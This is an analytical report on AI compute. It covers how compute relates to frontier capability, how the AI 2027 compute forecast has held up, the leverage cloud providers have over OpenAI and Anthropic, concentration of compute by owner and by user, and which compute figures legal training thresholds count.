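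Chinese developers show how close a company can come to the frontier with much less compute. Z.ai's disclosed R&D compute spending was about a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Based on Arena's March ratings, voters would have preferred Anthropic's best model to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time. Meta's lab, by contrast, has roughly a million H100e and still trails the frontier.

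A follower, however, can save compute by copying published methods and training on the outputs of stronger models. These savings matter most below the frontier and do little to help it overtake the leaders.

The unexplained part of the regression is also weak evidence for the effect of talent, because it includes any reinforcement learning that the formula leaves out and errors in the estimates of training compute. Better algorithms come partly from compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends entirely on experimental compute. If they are right, a developer with better algorithms may have them because it had more R&D compute in earlier years. Settling this would require data on the staff, experiments and compute of many developers, which few publish.

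### The record of the AI 2027 compute forecast

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, estimates how many chips the world will produce, who will own them and who will use them. It counts Microsoft, which owns many chips, separately from OpenAI, which rents them, and Google's work on advanced AI separately from the rest of Google. It then divides the leading company's compute among training runs, experiments, synthetic data, AI researchers and customers. In the AI 2027 scenario, capability depends on the training runs and on how much AI speeds up research.

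Its estimates for the end of 2024 were mostly a little high. It estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e, while Epoch AI later estimated 384,000. For Anthropic it estimated 360,000, against Epoch AI's 209,000, partly because it counted a new cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips. That cluster alone would be about 260,000 H100e, so if Epoch AI's median is right, much of it was not yet running. The two estimates for SpaceXAI were almost identical.

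As a partial check on the projected shares for 2027, the middle column below divides Epoch AI's medians by its rough figure of 16 million H100e in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If only 12 million were running, each share in that column would be a third higher.

| Lab | Share of world AI compute, end 2024 (AI 2027) | Share, end 2025 (from Epoch AI) | Share, end 2027 (AI 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
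| OpenAI | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's lab | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 4% | 12% |

All five were on or ahead of a steady path to their 2027 shares, although they will eventually run out of room to grow. The projected world total for the end of 2025, 18 million H100e, was also close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold. Two of the forecast's assumptions look worse. It has SpaceXAI using every chip it owns, which stopped being true in May 2026, and it has the leading company spending $30 to $40 billion on compute in 2026, well below OpenAI's plan of about $50 billion.

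AI 2027's projections for training runs were off by much more. It projected a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> by February 2026. GPT-4.5's run probably used no more than about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even with the longest duration and the most chips that Epoch AI considers plausible. If the AI Futures Project is right that no company had used substantially more for a run by early 2026, the February 2026 projection was at least eight times too high.

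The forecast assumed that 40% of the leading company's compute would go to training runs and only 4 to 6% to experiments until 2027. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its R&D compute spending, and most of the rest went to research. The forecast probably gave experiments far too little compute, although its training category also includes runs that never led to a release.

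In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) raises this to between 70% and 90%, though it drops some older predictions from the comparison. The leading company's fleet grew about as fast as AI 2027 projected, but its training runs fell far short, and capability was only somewhat behind. That pattern fits accessible or R&D compute better than single-run compute, but one scenario is weak evidence.

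The scenario also assumed that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project estimated the actual lead among the top US companies at zero to two months.

The group's newer model predicts capability from "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points, and software research adds further points every year. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* concedes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". The model's input data had not changed since December 2025, so they did not include Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026.

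## How renting gives cloud providers leverage over training

If R&D compute drives capability, the companies that supply it can speed up or slow down the developers that rent it. Most of the large companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic also build competing models. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in 2025 costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors.

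Anthropic describes a similar position in the risk factors of its prospectus, which Forlini quotes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these passages are evidence of what suppliers could do, but little evidence of what they have done.

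Better evidence of suppliers' conduct comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC ordered all five companies to provide information, which they did until September 2024, before Anthropic signed its largest contracts. The published version hides most company names, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding concerns.

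Providers have six main levers. The timings below are rough inferences from contract terms and the length of training runs.

| Lever | How soon it could affect a training run | Whether a provider has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets scarce chips | Months, since it mostly affects chips not yet delivered | Yes, mainly at the expense of small developers |
| Price | Weeks to months for short-term capacity, years for long contracts | Yes, though scarcity explains much of the increase |
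| Renewal and termination | About three months on the shortest notice period | SpaceX cannot give notice before January 2027 |
| Choice of chip | A year or more | Yes |
| Knowledge of the customer's needs | No direct effect | Providers have used it for planning |
| Control of sales | No direct effect | Yes |

### Who gets scarce chips first

When chips are scarce, a cloud provider has to divide them among its customers, its own AI lab and its other products. A developer would normally keep the chips it has already reserved, so a provider that favoured someone else would mainly reduce or delay that developer's next delivery. The developer's current training run would continue, but its next one would start later or use fewer chips.

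The FTC's documents show providers rationing in this way. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed bursts of GPU capacity but could not commit to long contracts. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips on the major clouds. This rationing probably benefited large developers with long contracts.

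A large developer can still suffer if it has only one supplier. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. Such a delay does more harm under an exclusive arrangement, because the developer cannot make up the shortfall elsewhere. By 2026 OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave.

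Microsoft may simply have had too few chips, since it told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity. None of this shows a provider holding chips back to weaken a rival lab, and Google has kept renting chips to Anthropic that its own lab, DeepMind, could have used.

### Price

A long contract usually protects a developer from price rises until it expires. A developer that needs more chips before then has to pay the market price. Anthropic bought about half of its compute that way in the third quarter of 2026.

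Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. Anthropic did not publish how much more the short-term compute cost than multi-year compute. If it cost twice as much, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion and would otherwise have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

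These prices show that suppliers can charge a great deal when a developer is in a hurry. Chips were scarce for everyone, though, so the prices are not evidence that any provider singled Anthropic out.

Providers also use low prices to attract and keep large developers. The FTC found that some discounts in the partnerships were significantly larger than certain advertised discounts. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services to customers who committed to three years. A developer that lost a 56% discount would pay about 2.3 times as much per chip-hour. FTC staff did not compare the partners' prices with other large customers' privately negotiated prices, so it is unclear how much of the discount depended on the partnership.

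### Renewal and termination

Anthropic's three big cloud contracts last until 2033 or later, so it will be a long time before those providers can put pressure on it by refusing to renew. SpaceX can put pressure on it much sooner, because from early 2027 it can end its agreements on 90 days' notice.

If SpaceX gave notice a month into a four-month pretraining run on SpaceX chips, Anthropic would have barely enough time to finish the run and none for another. Anthropic planned to use the first SpaceX site mainly to serve subscribers, so losing it would probably affect training indirectly, because Anthropic would have to serve some of those customers with chips it had been using for research.

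SpaceX apparently received about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. If its chips cost twice as much as the rest, they made up about a third of Anthropic's computing capacity. If Anthropic lost them and spread the loss evenly, its R&D compute would fall by a third, which would slow software progress by roughly 17% under the 0.45 exponent in Tadepalli's model. If Anthropic instead kept customer compute unchanged and took the whole loss from R&D, which accounted for about 60% of its compute spending in 2025, software progress would slow by roughly 30%. Its training runs would also have to shrink, an effect the model leaves out.

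The slowdown would last until Anthropic found replacement chips. If notice came while capacity was still scarce, that could take many months, and the replacements would probably be expensive.

### Choice of chip

Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and can offer cheap capacity or investment to developers that use them. According to InterCapital, Amazon committed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, alongside Anthropic's ten-year contract for capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. At least one provider indicated to the FTC that its partnership was a way to keep a major developer from training solely on a competitor's chips.

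The choice of chip affects training for years because developers write much of their software for a particular chip. Programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, run only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's. When the FTC published its study, customers could rent Amazon's and Google's chips only through those companies' own clouds. A developer that trained on Amazon's Trainium chips would therefore have had to switch chips to leave Amazon's cloud.

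FTC staff use OpenAI to illustrate how long changing cloud providers can take. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and was apparently still moving them in December 2020, 17 months later. The example is weak because the evidence for the later date is a single change to the public code of GPT-2, labelled "move to azure". GPT-2 was an old model by then, so the change is little evidence of where OpenAI was training its new ones.

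Developers also gain some influence over the chips. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future versions of Trainium. A participant in one of the partnerships estimated that such co-design had improved the chips' performance for their price. But a developer that plans its next training run around a chip still in design depends on the provider to deliver it on time.

### Knowledge of the customer's needs

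A developer must tell its provider well in advance how much capacity it needs and what kind. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one provider could see how many customers its partner's own service had, and followed its weekly revenue. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information.

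Some providers learned about their partners' models as well as their businesses. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. These rights came with large investments, and a developer that only rents chips would probably not have to give up as much.

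This knowledge could help the provider build a rival model over a year or more, and could reveal how badly a customer needs chips when the two negotiate their next contract. It would not slow a training run. The documents show providers using the information to plan data centres and develop models, but do not show them using it to pressure a customer.

Just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described how extensive such rights could be. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights to continue its work: "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything".

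### Sales through the provider's cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell developers' models to their own cloud customers, which gives them some influence over when a developer releases a model and how much it earns. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the provider's cloud offered it. The developer also could not reserve substantially better models for its own service.

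Such a term can delay a release but does not affect the training run. The provider's share of revenue affects training only by reducing the money available for compute. According to Epoch AI, the $360 million that Anthropic paid its cloud partners in 2025 was about 8% of its revenue. It was only about 5% of what Anthropic spent on cloud computing, so it would have bought little extra compute. The share probably matters more now that Anthropic sells more through these clouds.

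### How developers can push back

Renting from several suppliers protects a developer better over years than over months. Anthropic's largest cloud contract, with Google, makes up only about 14% of everything the company has signed for, so it could lose any one cloud provider and still have most of its planned capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, however, half of its compute spending apparently went to SpaceX.

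Anthropic's software for assigning work to different chips makes it easier to switch suppliers. According to Forlini, the company says the software took years of investment to build and reduces its dependence on any one supplier. But the software helps little once a pretraining run has started on one type of chip, and it cannot help if no other supplier has spare capacity.

#### Purchase commitments

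Providers also depend on large developers. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in orders that Amazon's cloud business had yet to fulfil on 30 September 2026. Amazon would risk a lot of future revenue if it failed to deliver.

How much bargaining power this gives Anthropic depends on whether Amazon could find another customer. One provider in the FTC study thought its spending on AI data centres carried little risk because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner could not pay. That is probably true of Nvidia chips while they are scarce, but less so of Trainium, which needs software that few other companies have written. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, assuming those chips accounted for half of the power Anthropic used.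 Amazon would have struggled to find other customers for that much Trainium quickly.

The same commitments could weaken Anthropic if demand fell. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments and might have to ask them for easier terms. However, Sean puts its cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at about $146.7 billion, roughly twice what its signed commitments require over the next year.

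#### Suppliers as shareholders

Amazon and Google would also lose money as shareholders if they damaged Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google owned about 14% of the company and that estimates of Amazon's stake were in the mid-to-high teens. At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, each stake was worth well over $100 billion. Amazon's Anthropic holdings added $16.8 billion to its pre-tax profit in the first quarter of 2026.

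This gives both companies a strong reason to keep supplying Anthropic, but does not oblige them to give it priority over their own products. Google could still decide that a better Gemini model was worth more than the resulting fall in the value of its Anthropic shares.

#### Nvidia's largest indirect customer

OpenAI's demand matters to Nvidia as well as to the clouds OpenAI rents from. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) attributes "a meaningful amount of our revenue" to one AI developer's cloud purchases, and that developer is very likely OpenAI. Companies often name a customer that accounts for more than 10% of revenue, but it is unclear from Nvidia's wording whether this developer passed that threshold.

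Epoch AI's estimates suggest a similar scale. They put OpenAI's fleet, mostly Nvidia chips, at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about an eighth of the more than 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold. Given the range of the fleet estimate, the share could be between about a tenth and a sixth.

If OpenAI cut its orders, its cloud providers might buy fewer chips, so Nvidia has a reason to help OpenAI find capacity. But OpenAI has limited influence over Nvidia as long as other customers would buy the same chips. That influence would grow if there were a surplus of chips, or if OpenAI's own chip became a realistic alternative.

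#### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct, the plan to lease capacity from partners that manage the sites, would reduce Anthropic's dependence on clouds that compete with it. Anthropic expects Direct to "represent a growing share" of its investment in compute and to save money in the long term. Rent on the five-year leases averages about $25 billion a year, compared with a third-quarter compute bill equivalent to about $40 billion a year.

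Under Direct, Anthropic's partners are less likely to have a competing AI lab that needs the same chips, but Anthropic will still depend on other companies for land, power, chips and loans. Forlini lists Broadcom as Anthropic's largest infrastructure partner in 2026, with up to $42 billion in potential financing, followed by Google with $20 billion and Amazon with $15 billion. So the companies Anthropic is trying to depend on less are also helping to finance its infrastructure.

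### Competition authorities

FTC staff identified two ways the partnerships might restrict the supply of compute. A provider that owns part of one developer might limit the chips it offers to that developer's rivals. Exclusive contracts might also keep large developers from using smaller clouds, which would then struggle to expand and offer an alternative.

The staff listed these as areas to watch and did not assess whether any company had broken the law. They wrote that the effect on competition would depend on the available substitutes and on conditions among cloud providers and developers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, was more forceful in its press release, warning that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

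The commissioners voted to release the study on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed in part and dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new administration to examine the AI sector more closely, because Republican commissioners had also called for tougher enforcement against large technology companies. But *Cloud and Competition Policy*, published by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in August 2025, still described the study's significance as uncertain.

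### Influence over what developers train

Providers clearly affect the cost of training. The evidence that they affect its pace is weaker, since it consists mostly of shortages, late deliveries and contract terms that nobody has yet used. There is little evidence that providers decide what developers train.

A developer that rents its chips still chooses the data, the training methods and the model's intended behaviour. The provider could stop a run by withdrawing the machines, but it could redirect the work only if its contract or shareholding gave it a say in the developer's decisions.

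Some cloud providers have had a say in developers' decisions. The FTC found that at least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and that at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. One also gave the provider input on a subject that the FTC redacted. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. FTC staff noted that providers had used their partnership rights to varying degrees, but did not report a case in which a provider changed what a developer trained.

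Anthropic's share structure gives its suppliers little formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Those shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unrelated buyer. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

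Investment conditions could still give suppliers some influence. Google has promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, and up to $20 billion of Amazon's latest commitment has similar conditions. Milestones based on revenue would give Google and Amazon little say over Anthropic's models, but milestones that require using a particular chip could affect how Anthropic designs them, because developers may build a model to suit the chips that will train it.

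## How compute concentration changes when users are counted instead of owners

Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, but use is less concentrated. The five labs with the most compute probably used well under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A cloud provider's leverage over a developer depends partly on how many other companies could supply the same capacity, and concentrated ownership leaves the developer few large suppliers to choose from.

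### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The fourth quarter of 2025 was the latest quarter in Epoch AI's data at the end of November 2026.

The five own about 60% of Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which relies on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers and on analysts' estimates. Their overall share is higher because Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e during 2025, while the world total roughly tripled. Google's faster growth probably explains much of the recent rise in concentration.

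In April 2026, Epoch AI put the five companies' share lower, at about two-thirds, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%". Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. It corrected the error on 15 April, which removed about 1 million H100e from the world total. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e are 68% of 21 million and 71% of 20 million, so the correction accounts for most of the difference. The rise from the early figures to the current one therefore does not reflect a real increase in concentration.

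Google's own share is less certain than the total. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36% after experts said Google had moved to newer chips faster than Epoch had assumed. Without that revision, the estimate for Google would be about a million H100e lower, or roughly 21% of the world total instead of 25%. Google would probably still be the largest owner.

### Which total to divide by

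Epoch AI's median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The labs' share of the world's compute depends on the deployment lag, and Epoch AI gives world totals for three cases.

| World total (H100e) | What it counts | Five labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 31% |
| 16 million | Chips running, if deployment takes one quarter | 38% |
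| 12 million | Chips running, if deployment takes two quarters | 51% |

The 20 million figure is a poor match for the labs' 6.1 million because it includes chips in warehouses and half-built data centres, while the labs' estimates count only working chips. The 16 million figure is the best single choice because a lag of up to one quarter fits CoreWeave's installation times in 2025.

The 51% is too high even if deployment takes two quarters, because the medians for DeepMind and Meta's lab allow for a lag of only about one quarter. A two-quarter lag would leave about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's running, instead of 69% and 74%. DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's lab about 0.84 million. The five labs' total would fall to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million.

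Errors in the individual estimates matter about as much as the lag. If those errors are unrelated, the five labs' total is roughly 5 to 7.5 million H100e, or 31% to 47% of 16 million. Counting the machines Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could add almost 3 percentage points.

Google's fleet shows where some of the remaining compute goes. Epoch AI's median inputs imply this split at the end of 2025:

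| Use of Google's chips | H100e |
|---|---|
| Not yet running | 1.56 million |
| Google DeepMind, including Gemini for customers | 1.58 million |
| Google's other products, such as advertising and search | 0.74 million |
| Cloud customers, including Anthropic | 1.1 million |

Meta's recommendation systems used about another 0.8 million. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but suggests it went to smaller language model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and work on images, audio, biology and robotics.

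### An index of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25<sup>2</sup>, or 2,500. Squaring gives large companies most of the weight, so gaps in the data on small ones have little effect on the score. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

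The table below gives each company's share of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and of the 16 million H100e then running. The ownership shares for Microsoft and Amazon are rough. Subtracting Oracle's roughly one million H100e leaves Microsoft and Amazon with about 29.5% between them, and Epoch AI's estimates of their Nvidia purchases suggest that Microsoft has more.

| Company | Share owned | Share used |
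|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 14.5% |
| Microsoft | About 17% | Unknown |
| Amazon | About 12.5% | Unknown |
| Meta | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Oracle | About 5% | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | Unknown |
| SpaceX | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 10.9% |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 7.4% |
| Everyone else | 22% | 52%, including the unknowns above |

This count includes the advertising and search systems of Google and Meta as well as their labs, which raises the five companies' share of use from 38% to 48%.

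For owners, the squares of the named companies' shares add up to about 1,250. The remaining 22%, which belongs to dozens of cloud companies, Chinese firms and others, would add at most about 50. An even split between Microsoft and Amazon would change the result by about 10 points.

When compute is counted by user, the five known companies contribute about 530 to the index. If all the other users were small, the index would be below 600. It could be higher, because Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and Epoch AI does not know on what scale. But even if five companies split the other 52%, each using about as much as OpenAI, the index would be about 1,070. By this measure, ownership was more concentrated than use at the end of 2025.

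### Market power and access to the frontier

An index of 1,250 is equivalent to eight equal owners. That would be a fairly competitive market if all eight sold the same thing to anyone who wanted it, but Meta had no cloud business and Google kept about half its machine-learning compute for itself. For companies that rent chips out, the index is about 1,400, counting only the cloud half of Google's chips and leaving out Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese firms. This assumes that Microsoft and Amazon rent out all their chips, which they do not.

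Many developers have even fewer suppliers than this figure suggests. At the time of the FTC's study, a developer whose software ran only on TPUs had a single supplier, so its market had an index of 10,000. Long contracts also tie up much of the capacity. A competition authority would learn more from each cloud's unsold capacity, by type of chip, than from total ownership.

The index for users is low mainly because a great many companies use a little compute each. Few of them could train a leading model, so the low index is not evidence that many companies can reach the frontier. If the five labs are treated as a market of their own, the index is about 2,200, close to the minimum of 2,000 for any five companies, so the labs are fairly evenly matched.

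For a newcomer, the cost of renting chips is probably a bigger obstacle than not owning them, since OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while owning almost none. Renting a fleet the size of SpaceXAI's, the smallest of the five, would cost $7 to $8 billion a year at typical contract prices from August 2025, and about $24 billion at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. A newcomer content to trail the leaders could spend far less, as Chinese developers have.

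### If two developers keep growing faster

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI starts them at 20% and has them quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)<sup>t</sup>

The two companies' combined share reaches 41% in mid-2028 and 84% at the end of 2030. If the two were equal in size by then, they would contribute about 3,500 to the users' concentration index, almost three times the owners' index today.

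The result depends on the ratio of two growth rates, and both are uncertain. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the amount sold each quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its annual growth will then fall towards 2.5-fold.

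| Two developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 41% | 84% |
| 4× | 3.3× | 32% | 52% |
| 4× | 2.5× | 65% | Reaches 100% after 3.4 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 32% | 50% |
| 3× | 3× | 20% | 20% |

The fourfold growth rate is the weaker assumption. OpenAI's computing power grew that fast in 2024 and 2025, but the more recent growth rates from You, fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, are for spending. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If rental prices fell in step, tripling spending would buy almost four times the compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and after a rise of that size, tripling spending buys only 2.3 times as much.

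OpenAI's target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 also implies slower growth. With power rising 74% a year, its chips would have to become 2.3 times as efficient each year for its compute to quadruple annually.

The two companies would also have to take capacity from others. A combined 84% share would leave 16% for everyone else, about what DeepMind and Meta's lab together used at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own their chips and are unlikely to give up nearly all of them. Other customers hold much of their rented capacity under long contracts, though a developer can sometimes rent a site a competitor was using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

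A developer that already has most of the world's compute can expand its share only about as fast as the world's total grows. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling the developer's compute every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Slower growth in compute would not stop progress, because even constant spending adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

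Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects concentration to come slightly sooner. He forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese financial news item from 华尔街见闻. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt, so the additions soon provide more compute than everything installed before.

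If the two companies took half of all new compute, their share of the total would approach half but never exceed it, because everyone else would get the other half on equally good chips. The forecast therefore requires them to take more than half of what the world adds in 2028. Epoch AI projects that they will have 47% by the end of that year and pass half in early 2029, so the two forecasts differ by months.

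### Counting the same chip twice

The hyperscalers' 71% and the five labs' 38% add up to 109% because many chips are in both figures. The first counts chips by owner and the second by user. For example, the 470,000 H100e that Anthropic used in Indiana at the end of 2025 belong in Amazon's total as owner and in Anthropic's as user, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Chains of rental make the error larger. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some chips from specialised clouds and rents them out to its own customers. If CoreWeave owned a chip, Microsoft rented it and OpenAI used it, a list of each company's compute could include that chip three times. Contracts can be double-counted in the same way, because Microsoft's commitment to the cloud company and OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft can both refer to the same building.

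Epoch AI avoids double counting by keeping two datasets. One assigns every rented chip to the cloud company that owns it. The other assigns it to the developer that uses it, and so excludes chips that Google rents to Anthropic from DeepMind's total. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Nvidia chips by owner or operator and does not count them again under tenants. Readers can add totals within any one of these lists, but not across them.

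SpaceX has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic since May 2026, so a ranking that credits SpaceXAI with everything SpaceX owns and Anthropic with everything it rents counts the whole site twice.

### Counts by country

Compute can be assigned to a country by the owner's headquarters, the data centre's location or the user's nationality. Suppose Oracle installed a chip in Malaysia and rented it to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company and an existing Oracle customer. The chip would be American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

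The gap between the United States and China is wider when compute is counted by owner than by location. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, quoting a *New York Times* article that relies on Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies' holdings at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly 6% of the world total. The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX own 78%, so American companies had at least 13 times as much as Chinese ones. By location, Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The investment research firm Bernstein's estimate is similar, with China's AI computing power in 2025 at around 14% of the American level.

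Smuggling probably explains much of the gap. The 1.16 million figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise China's share to between 7% and 14%. The American share is lower by location than by owner because US companies also build data centres abroad.

Counting by user would raise China's share again, because some Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. It would also raise the American share of compute in any country where OpenAI or Anthropic rents capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only five American labs, so they are not yet enough for such a count.

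## Which compute figure legal thresholds count

The main laws on advanced AI count the operations a developer uses to train a model, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. A developer that crosses a training-compute threshold takes on duties such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents.

### Where the lines are

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's.

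| Law or proposal | Training compute | Further test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the presumption | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
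| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Separate trigger for large data centres | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | Not public in final form | Anthropic is revising it |

In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a small lab inside a large technology company meets the test through its parent. Whether a developer owns its chips does not affect these duties.

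The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different second test, covering developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the spending test with the revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing it.

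The federal draft became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential copy. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

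### What goes into the count

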